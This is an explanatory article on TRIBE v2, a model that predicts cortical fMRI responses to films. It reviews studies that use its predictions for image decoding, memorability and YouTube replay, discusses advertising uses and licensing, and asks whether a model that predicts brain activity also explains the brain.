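TRIBE v2's predictions have been most useful as extra training data for image decoders, programs that use a brain scan to work out which picture a person saw. The predictions help most when real scans are scarce. But in a test on YouTube videos, predicted brain activity did not indicate which moments people replay, so there is little evidence yet that advertisers could use the model to find the parts of a video that hold attention.

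### Synthetic scans for image decoders

An image decoder usually needs thousands of pictures paired with scans from the same person, which means many hours in the scanner. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, published in June 2026, Yohann Benchetrit and colleagues at Meta tested whether TRIBE v2 could supply some of these pairs. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They kept a share $p$ of one person's $N$ real training pairs.
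2. They chose $a$ times as many new pictures, none of which the person had seen, and had TRIBE v2 predict the response to each one, shown as a static video.
3. They trained a decoder on the mixture. Given a scan, it had to predict the picture's embedding in DINOv2, a vision network that TRIBE v2 does not use.
4. They tested the decoder on real scans only. For each scan, they ranked all the test pictures by how well their embeddings matched the prediction, and counted a success if the right picture was in the top ten.

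Given $N$ real pairs, the mixture contains $pN$ of them and $apN$ synthetic ones. With $N$ = 9,000, $p$ = 50% and $a$ = 4, that gives 4,500 real pairs and 18,000 synthetic ones. The decoder predicts DINOv2's embeddings. Predicting V-JEPA 2's would have made it more likely that the synthetic scans helped merely because TRIBE v2 computes them from those same embeddings.

The real scans came from two public datasets, neither of which TRIBE v2 had trained on:

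| | Natural Scenes Dataset | BOLD5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Scanner | 7 tesla | 3 tesla |
| Training pictures per person | 9,000 | About 4,800 |
| Test pictures | 1,000 | 112 |
| Time per picture | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Full training set | 10 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Top-ten successes by chance | 1% | 9% |

The researchers trained two kinds of decoder, a ridge regression and a deeper neural network. The next table shows how many hours of real scans per person each one needed. The "full score" is the same decoder's score when trained on all the real data and no synthetic data.

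| | Natural Scenes, ridge | Natural Scenes, deep | BOLD5000, ridge | BOLD5000, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, real data only | 10 | 10 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Full score, with synthetic data | 7 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| About 90% of the full score, with synthetic data | 5 | 7 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

Synthetic data therefore saved about 3 hours of scanning on the Natural Scenes Dataset and 9 hours on BOLD5000 for the ridge decoder, but only about an hour on each for the deep decoder. The last row makes the savings look larger than they are, because a decoder trained on half of the real scans alone would reach a good part of the full score.

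Adding synthetic data improved top-ten accuracy by up to 68% over a decoder trained on the same real scans alone. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the ridge decoder's best gain was 53%, with one hour of real scans and eight times as much synthetic data. The reported figures imply that this decoder reached only about 28% of the full score with the real scans alone, and 43% with the synthetic data added.

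Two controls show that the content of the predictions matters. Neither random noise nor synthetic scans assigned to the wrong pictures helped as much as correctly matched synthetic scans. With four times as much synthetic as real data, the ridge decoder scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher with matched scans than with mismatched ones on the Natural Scenes Dataset, and 7.1 points higher on BOLD5000. The difference was positive in all eight participants. Benchetrit and colleagues do not report a control that makes the synthetic scans with a simpler encoding model, so it is unclear whether one would work as well as TRIBE v2.

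The ridge decoder stopped improving at about four to eight times as much synthetic as real data, and the deep decoder usually at about four times. Adding more could lower accuracy. Benchetrit and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of synthetic data teaches the decoder how responses vary with the picture, while a large amount increasingly exposes it to the differences between an average brain and the participant's own.

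Decoders trained only on synthetic scans did poorly. The ridge decoder was at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and slightly above chance on BOLD5000, while the deep decoder was above chance on both. The above-chance results are still notable because these decoders had never trained on a real scan from the person whose scans they decoded.

The headline figures are best cases, because the researchers compared 48 combinations of real and synthetic data on the test scans. They advise other laboratories to choose the ratio of real to synthetic data on separate validation data. The "full" Natural Scenes training set is also incomplete, because each participant saw every picture three times and the researchers kept only one of the three responses. A laboratory that has repeated scans might gain less from synthetic ones.

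Synthetic data also improved a program that reconstructs the picture instead of choosing it from a list. Adding an equal amount of synthetic data to all the real training data raised the correlation between the pixels of the reconstruction and the original from 0.055 to 0.145. Seven of eight quality measures improved for all four participants. Doubling the synthetic data undid part of the gain.

Replacing real scans at the testing stage works less well. *EmoMind* (2026) presents a decoder that estimates a viewer's emotions from fMRI and uses them to write captions for video clips. With real scans, clips that differed more in decoded emotion also tended to get captions that differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.635. With TRIBE v2's predictions, the correlation was 0.166. The emotion decoders had been fitted to individual people, so they may not have suited the average response that TRIBE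 v2 predicts.

### Which videos people remember

A prediction about viewers' behaviour does not need to pass through a simulated brain. V-JEPA 2's embeddings already describe the video, and a regression can use them directly. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, compared the two approaches by predicting how well people remember short clips. The scores are rank correlations with measured memorability:

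| Input to the regression | Memento10k, 499 clips | VideoMem, 820 clips |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 embeddings | 0.594 | 0.368 |
| TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses | 0.544 | 0.415 |

The brain predictions did worse than the embeddings on one dataset and better on the other in all ten random splits of the data. Rodrigues had planned to test whether they would score at least 0.02 higher than the embeddings on Memento10k, and they did not. The brain predictions also transferred poorly between datasets. A regression trained on VideoMem and tested on Memento10k scored 0.139 with brain predictions and 0.450 with the embeddings.

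Even the win on VideoMem needs checking, because the embeddings in this comparison may have come from a smaller video network than the one in the released TRIBE v2. Each embedding had 1,024 numbers, whereas TRIBE v2's version of V-JEPA 2 produces 1,408. If so, the brain predictions had an advantage unrelated to the brain. Rodrigues warns that using predicted responses as features for tasks about people is "spreading faster than its validation".

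### Which moments people replay

YouTube shows a "most replayed" curve for popular videos, which indicates how often viewers return to each part. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, published in July 2026, Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey tested whether predicted brain activity follows this curve. They ran the released TRIBE v2 weights on the first minute of 48 videos, including music, comedy, talks and science, and condensed each second's prediction to one number:

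$$e(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\hat{y}_v(t)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_v(t)$ is the predicted signal at vertex $v$, and $V$ is 20,484. The result is large when the predicted signal is far from its usual level across much of the cortex. Squaring makes a fall of 0.5 count as much as a rise of 0.5, so a sudden silence can register as strong "engagement".

Viewers often replay the opening of a video, and the predicted response often declines after the start, so the two curves can correlate even if their moment-to-moment changes are unrelated. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a parabola to each curve, subtracted it, and correlated what was left. This partial correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Soundtrack loudness did about as well, at 0.040, and the amount of on-screen motion scored −0.061.

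A correlation much above 0.15 is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The replay curves are consistent enough that a perfect predictor could reach about 0.9, so noise in the curves doesn't explain the low correlation. Restricting the measure to visual, auditory, frontal or other regions did not raise the correlation.

The researchers trained a regression to predict replays from the whole pattern of predicted brain activity, but it learned the typical shape of a replay curve, which a parabola does not fully remove. On videos left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with replays, the same as a prediction that used only the average replay curve of the training videos. With a more flexible curve in place of the parabola, the correlation dropped to 0.14, and the predictions matched other videos' replay curves just as well (0.15). Anyone who trains a model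 on replay data could easily mistake an effect of position in the video for an effect of its content.

Sahu and Pandey blame averaging, arguing that a model trained to predict the typical response loses the differences between people and between moments that a behavioural signal would depend on. Their evidence is that V-JEPA 2's embeddings matched a video's own replay curve slightly better than other videos' curves (0.12 against 0.05), while the predicted brain activity did not. But that difference was borderline, with p-values from 0.004 to 0.06 depending on how they extracted the embeddings.

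Averaging over people may not be the main problem. The replay curve is itself an average over many viewers, so comparing it with an average brain response isn't obviously wrong. The researchers also built separate encoding models for four people and measured how similar their predicted responses were from moment to moment. Earlier work had linked such similarity in real recordings to audience preferences, but here its correlation with replays was −0.04. The researchers did not scan anyone watching these videos, so it is unclear whether TRIBE v2 lost the signal or real cortical activity would not have contained it.

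The test has other limits. In earlier studies with real scans, activity in reward areas predicted which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed, but the released model does not cover the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deep in the brain. Also, all 48 videos were already popular, with a median of 13 million views. Their popularity matters most for a second test, in which the average predicted response did not identify the more viewed videos either (a rank correlation of −0.09). A comparison that included unpopular videos might give a different result.

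### Hopes and worries about advertising

Meta's announcement describes uses in neuroscience, medicine and AI development, but does not mention advertising. The Keyword, a marketing news site, wrote that TRIBE v2 can detect "spikes in engagement or moments where attention drops", with detail that traditional metrics cannot provide. The YouTube result counts against this claim, although replaying, paying attention and buying something are different behaviors.

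There are also tools, such as *TRIBE v2 — Creative Neural Scoring*, a website that rates advertisements. Its example scores 27.1 out of 100 overall, with 45.2 for emotion and 23.7 for attention. The peak value listed beside the emotion score is 0.001. If that is TRIBE v2's raw output, the predicted response in the "emotion" regions never rose noticeably above its usual level. None of the tests above supports reading these scores as measures of emotion or attention.

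Meio e Mensagem's *Diferenciação em xeque* (2026), an opinion piece in the Brazilian advertising press, asks what advantage advertisers would have left if neural pre-testing became a standard feature of advertising platforms. Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, argues that Meta would profit from this, because advertisements optimised with TRIBE v2 would probably run on Meta's own platforms. The licence weakens this argument for now because it prohibits others from using the model commercially, but it does not bind Meta itself.

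Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* warns of the risk of manipulation and intrusive influence on behaviour, and treats the non-commercial licence as a sign of caution. Sahu and Pandey are also concerned about manipulative media, but note that their negative result reduces this concern for this method.

In *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, Naveen A considers covert brain reading with fMRI physically implausible because it requires a multimillion-dollar scanner, but worries that progress on models like TRIBE v2 will speed up decoding from portable sensors, which companies already sell under unclear rules. Naveen A proposes disclosure of the training data behind commercial and clinical brain models, audits of models fine-tuned on identifiable people's recordings, and a clear legal distinction between encoding research and the use of decoders.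 Only the disclosure rule would clearly apply to a tool that scores advertisements, since such a tool doesn't need brain data from viewers.

### Licence, access and running cost

The code and weights have a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them for non-commercial purposes with credit. Scoring advertisements for paying clients seems to conflict with that licence. Users also need access to Llama 3.2. According to the instructions on GitHub, they have to request permission on Hugging Face and log in with a personal access token.

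Running the model is slow. Sahu and Pandey needed 6 to 13 minutes on a graphics processor for each one-minute clip. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, the study of charts, 120 three-second videos took about an hour on a V100, or 30 seconds each. Both rates are roughly ten seconds of computing per second of video, so a two-hour film would take most of a day.

Nearly all of this time goes into the three frozen networks. *State of Mind* (2026), which compares several brain models, reports that the trained part of TRIBE v2 takes 5.3 milliseconds per minute of predicted fMRI on a newer A100 processor. Researchers who save the predictions can reanalyse them with little computation.

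Synthetic scans require computing time instead of scanner time. At 30 seconds per picture, generating scans for 18,000 pictures would take 150 hours on one V100 GPU. But the predictions are the same for every participant, so a laboratory could reuse most of them.

The chart study reports a peak memory use of 1.07 gigabytes, compared with the 16 that Brain Encoding Response Generator recommends, and concludes that much smaller processors would be enough. The lower figure probably leaves out the video network. The trained part of TRIBE v2 needs only about 0.7 gigabytes, but V-JEPA 2's giant version has about a billion weights, which need at least 2 gigabytes even at two bytes each. Llama's three billion weights add another 6 gigabytes or more when the input contains speech, so the 16-gigabyte recommendation is safer.

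The released weights cover only the cortex, so anyone studying deeper regions needs to train a separate version on suitable fMRI recordings. Sahu and Pandey left this for later work because the recordings they wanted, which include the nucleus accumbens, require registered access.

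## Does predicting the brain's responses explain how the brain works?

TRIBE v2 predicts where and when the cortex responds to a film, but it does not show how neurons produce that response. It could still help explain the brain if researchers use it to generate hypotheses and then test them on people. So far, most published tests of the model have checked known results.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help to explain the brain, and about whether an explanation requires a model of the body. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate on these questions between Bing Wen Brunton, a biology professor at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist who once worked on brain-computer interfaces at Meta. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026),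 several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more brain data.

### One model for many findings

d'Ascoli and colleagues begin with the complaint that cognitive neuroscience is fragmented. Some studies map the response to motion, others the response to faces or written words, and each has its own stimuli, participants and analysis. They argue that a single model can bring these findings together, and they compare the change to the one that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, brought to structural biology.

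TRIBE v2 can help researchers compare experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an area that responds to faces also responds to sentences about people. The published results may come from different participants and scanners, which makes them hard to compare. With TRIBE v2, the researcher can simulate both experiments on the same 20,484 vertices. The model's success with several classic contrasts suggests that this comparison would be worth making.

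Collecting results in one model is different from explaining them by one principle. Newton's law of gravitation unified separate findings in one short equation. The released TRIBE v2 has about 177 million weights, plus billions in the three frozen networks, and nobody can tell from them why faces activate the fusiform gyrus. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge the "black box" problem but claim that the model learns interpretable representations. Their main evidence comes from the model's output layer.

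### Five networks in the output layer

In the output layer for unseen subjects, the weights for each of the 1,152 curves form a map of the cortex. That is too many maps to interpret by eye, so d'Ascoli and colleagues summarised them using independent component analysis (ICA).

ICA assumes that the maps are mixtures of a few underlying patterns and tries to recover those patterns:

$$\underset{1152 \times 20484}{W} \;\approx\; \underset{1152 \times 5}{A}\;\;\underset{5 \times 20484}{S}$$

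The five rows of $S$ are the patterns, called components, and $A$ gives the amount of each component in each map. Many choices of $S$ fit equally well. For example, the three-vertex maps (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) are mixtures of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but also of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). ICA chooses components that are as statistically independent as possible. The values in a mixture of independent patterns tend to follow a bell curve, so ICA finds components whose values depart from one as far as possible. With brain maps, this usually favours components that are strong in a few places and near zero elsewhere, like (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

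The five components resembled the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the motion area, the visual system and the default-mode network, a group of regions that is more active at rest than during many laboratory tasks. The researchers checked this with NeuroSynth, a tool that combines published imaging studies into a map for a keyword. Each component correlated strongly with only one of the five keyword maps.

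The paper calls these the "top five" components, which is misleading because the researchers set the number to five and, as they point out, ICA does not rank its components. They don't explain how they chose the five keywords. If they chose them after looking at the components, a good match is less surprising. They also don't report how much of the variation among the 1,152 maps the components capture.

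A bigger problem is that almost any model fitted to brain recordings should contain these networks. In 2006, Jessica Damoiseaux and colleagues found similar ones by applying ICA directly to scans of people at rest, with no stimulus and no model of one. The way TRIBE v2 learns makes the same outcome likely. In ordinary gradient descent, each update changes the weight of curve $k$ at vertex $v$ by an amount proportional to

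$$\sum_t z_k(t)\,\big(y_v(t)-\hat{y}_v(t)\big)$$

where $z_k(t)$ is the curve's value at second $t$ and the bracket is the prediction error. Across all vertices, the update is a weighted sum of error maps, and early in training these are nearly the same as the recorded brain maps. The learned weights are therefore roughly mixtures of brain recordings. (The optimiser that Meta used rescales each update, so this is only approximate.) Vertices in the auditory cortex rise and fall together in the recordings, so they should end up with similar weights whether or not the model has learned anything about sound.

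As a control, researchers could train the output layer on scans paired with the wrong films, so that it cannot learn to predict the response, and then repeat the ICA. If the same five networks appear, they come from the recordings alone. Researchers could also run ICA on the linear baseline's output layer to see whether the transformer makes any difference.

The analysis is still a useful check, since components made up of unrelated vertices would have been a bad sign. But it covers only the last step of the model. The components show which parts of the cortex have predicted responses that change together, but not which features of a film cause those changes. To find out, one could calculate how active each component is in each second of a film and look at the scenes where it peaks.

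### The right area for the wrong reason

A model can predict brain activity accurately for a misleading reason. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that learned only from written text but still predict activity in the auditory cortex. They can do this because words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. The models' embeddings contain information about the letters, and a regression can use that information to predict activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds.

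To test this explanation, Toneva's group located and disrupted the information about word length inside a language model. The model could then no longer predict responses in the auditory cortex. Toneva adds that the researchers caught the error only because they already understood this part of the brain fairly well.

The warning applies to TRIBE v2, which gets its text embeddings from Llama. Text is the best single input for predicting much of the prefrontal cortex, where neuroscientists know far less about what to expect and could easily mistake a similar coincidence for a discovery. Disrupting word length in the text-only version of TRIBE v2 would be a good first test, because the full model could get much the same information from the soundtrack.

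Toneva still argues that neuroscientists should use AI models, but as "model organisms", like the mouse or the fruit fly. These are complex systems that nobody designed to test a particular theory, and researchers have to study them before they can learn anything from them. A network has the advantage that an experimenter can change any part of it and observe the effect.

Toneva also proposes "brain-tuning", or training the pretrained network itself on brain recordings. TRIBE v2 keeps its pretrained networks frozen, so brain data cannot change how Llama represents a word. According to Toneva, brain-tuned language models predict responses in new people and to new stories, and they use features of speech beyond word length. Researchers could study these models to form new hypotheses about hearing. The main obstacle is that tuning a large network takes more brain data than a single study usually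 provides.

The Transmitter's *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (2026) objects that the label disregards the explanatory value of shared evolutionary history and may distort funding. The first objection is serious because mice and people inherited many cell types and circuits from a common ancestor, so a mechanism found in one is a reasonable guess about the other. Llama and the brain have no common ancestor, so every similarity between them needs its own evidence. Disrupting word length in a language model shows why its predictions worked, but learning how the auditory cortex tracks speech sounds still requires experiments on brains.

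### Planets without gravity

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes a broader argument, based on an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of artificial orbits generated with Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to infer the forces between the bodies, the results were nonsense, and the implied law of gravitation changed depending on which part of the data they looked at. The transformer had learned many rules of thumb that worked on its training data, but not the law that generated the data.

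If this can happen with data from a single known law, a good encoding score is weak evidence that TRIBE v2 has learned the principles by which the brain works. The essay argues that understanding requires compressing many observations into a short description. In the 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse of a neuron with four variables. A scientist can work through such a model in their head and apply it to new cases.

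One reply is that a model can help people find the short description even if it does not contain one. Lowet, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats*, trained a transformer on the flight paths of bats and the activity of neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for navigation. The model represented different routes with the same start and destination similarly, although they ran through different parts of the room. The researchers then found the same pattern in the recorded neurons, which fired at corresponding stages of the different routes and kept their relative order. People can describe this pattern in one sentence and check it in the recordings without using the transformer.

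Models of single neurons in the visual cortex have a longer record of this kind. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites several studies in which researchers used a model to find the image that should excite a neuron most, then confirmed the prediction in living animals. The paper's own analysis screened more than a million images per neuron, far more than any animal could view, but the paper lists the lack of direct experimental validation as its most important limitation. Researchers could test TRIBE v2 in the same way, by showing people in a scanner the images that Bladon and Bent optimised for the face area and checking whether they produce a stronger response than photographs of faces.

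Predictive models can also reveal gaps in existing theories. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) proposes this for models of behaviour, but the idea also applies to brain data. Suppose a theory about motion predicts a parietal area's response with a correlation of 0.10, while TRIBE v2 reaches 0.25 on the same films. Part of the response is then predictable but the theory doesn't account for it, so researchers know which area to study. They would still have to rule out coincidences like Toneva's before concluding what the theory is missing.

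### No brain areas that affect one another

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses philosopher of science Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which describe or predict a phenomenon without explaining it, and explanatory models, which identify the parts and activities that produce it.

By this standard, TRIBE v2 is a phenomenal model. In a brain, the auditory cortex sends signals to the language areas, and damage to one can change activity in the other. TRIBE v2 computes each vertex's response separately from the same 1,152 curves, so setting all the weights for the auditory cortex to zero would not change its predictions for the language areas. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model allows researchers to interpret neural function "through intervention", but it can simulate only interventions on the film, such as removing the dialogue,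 and not the effects of a stroke or a drug.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) discusses other models, which are built for such questions. These models start from equations for local circuits, including the receptors that drugs act on, and connect brain regions according to the brain's wiring. The paper recommends using TRIBE v2 as a complement to these models and a benchmark for them.

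### Is it a "digital twin"?

In engineering, a digital twin is usually a model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, and engineers keep the model up to date with measurements from that object. The bat study uses the term similarly, for a model of neurons that the researchers had recorded. Meta applied it to a model of an average person that receives no further measurements after training. The May 2026 paper uses a more restrained term, calling TRIBE v2 a "digital model" of the brain.

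d'Ascoli and colleagues state several limits that count against the stronger label. The last row of the table is not on their list:

| Limit | Example of what the model cannot predict |
|---|---|
| It treats the brain as a passive observer | The response to choosing an answer or reaching for a cup |
| It has no input for touch, smell or balance | The response to a handshake |
| It represents a static, healthy adult brain | How responses change in childhood or after a stroke |
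| fMRI is slow | Which of two areas responded first, if they were 50 milliseconds apart |
| It receives no information on the brain's current state | How a tired viewer's response differs from an alert one's |

They consider the first limit more fundamental than fMRI's resolution or the missing senses. The second question in the debate between Brunton and Mineault also concerns this limit. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that models of the brain, including foundation models, must take the body into account to provide any insight into biology. It gives the example of a dead trout that appears to swim upstream because its body bends in the current behind a rock. A network trained to reproduce this movement might learn an elaborate way of controlling it, although the trout's brain plays no part in it.

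The argument is strongest for movement. People lie still while watching films in a scanner, so TRIBE v2 probably loses little accuracy there by leaving out most of the body. But their eyes move, and what reaches the visual cortex depends on where they look. The essay also allows researchers to model parts of the nervous system separately and connect them later. TRIBE v2 could perhaps serve as a model of perception within a larger system, but it would need an input for eye movements and an output that could guide behaviour.

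A new Stanford University project will collect data that address some of these limits. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first of ten planned experiments, in which people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The researchers record brain activity with two methods, one after the other: 7-tesla MRI to show where it occurs, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to show when. Collecting the data should take five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility.

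### Adding the brain's current state

Information about the brain's current state matters. In the comparison by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, a linear model with access to recent scans did better than TRIBE v2's architecture.

NeuroWorld, which Dong and colleagues presented in August 2026, starts from real scans of the viewer. It compresses each scan into a list of numbers, the latent state $z_t$, and the film at that moment into another list, $a_t$. A transformer then predicts the next state from everything so far:

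$$\tilde{z}_{t+1} = P(z_1,\dots,z_t;\; a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

The model is trained to predict the next latent state rather than the next scan, which should reduce the capacity it uses to fit noise. But a network could predict the next state perfectly by giving every scan the same state, so Dong and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the states spread out.

To make a forecast, NeuroWorld starts with a short series of real scans, then uses each predicted state to predict the next. As it does so, it continues to receive the film, but only up to the point the viewer has reached. A separate decoder turns the states into predicted fMRI, with an output layer for each person. Dong and colleagues tested it on 30 people from three datasets, including their own, which has about seven hours of recordings from each of 20 people. They report that its multi-step forecasts were the best on all three datasets,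 at both short and long range.

Spectator, the model in *State of Mind*, uses three minutes of earlier scans by default. It divides the brain's state into a fast part, based on the last 7.5 seconds, and a slow part, each made up of 1,024 numbers. It fills in missing scans with its own forecasts.

A lead over TRIBE v2 would not show that either model explains the brain better, because both receive information that TRIBE v2 does not. The linear forecaster in *State of Mind*, which also uses past scans, is a fairer comparison. The latent states also need interpreting, because none of their numbers is labelled as tiredness or attention. Researchers could start by giving the model the same scene twice, once after scans from an alert viewer and once after scans from a drowsy one, and checking whether the two forecasts differ in the way the real recordings do.
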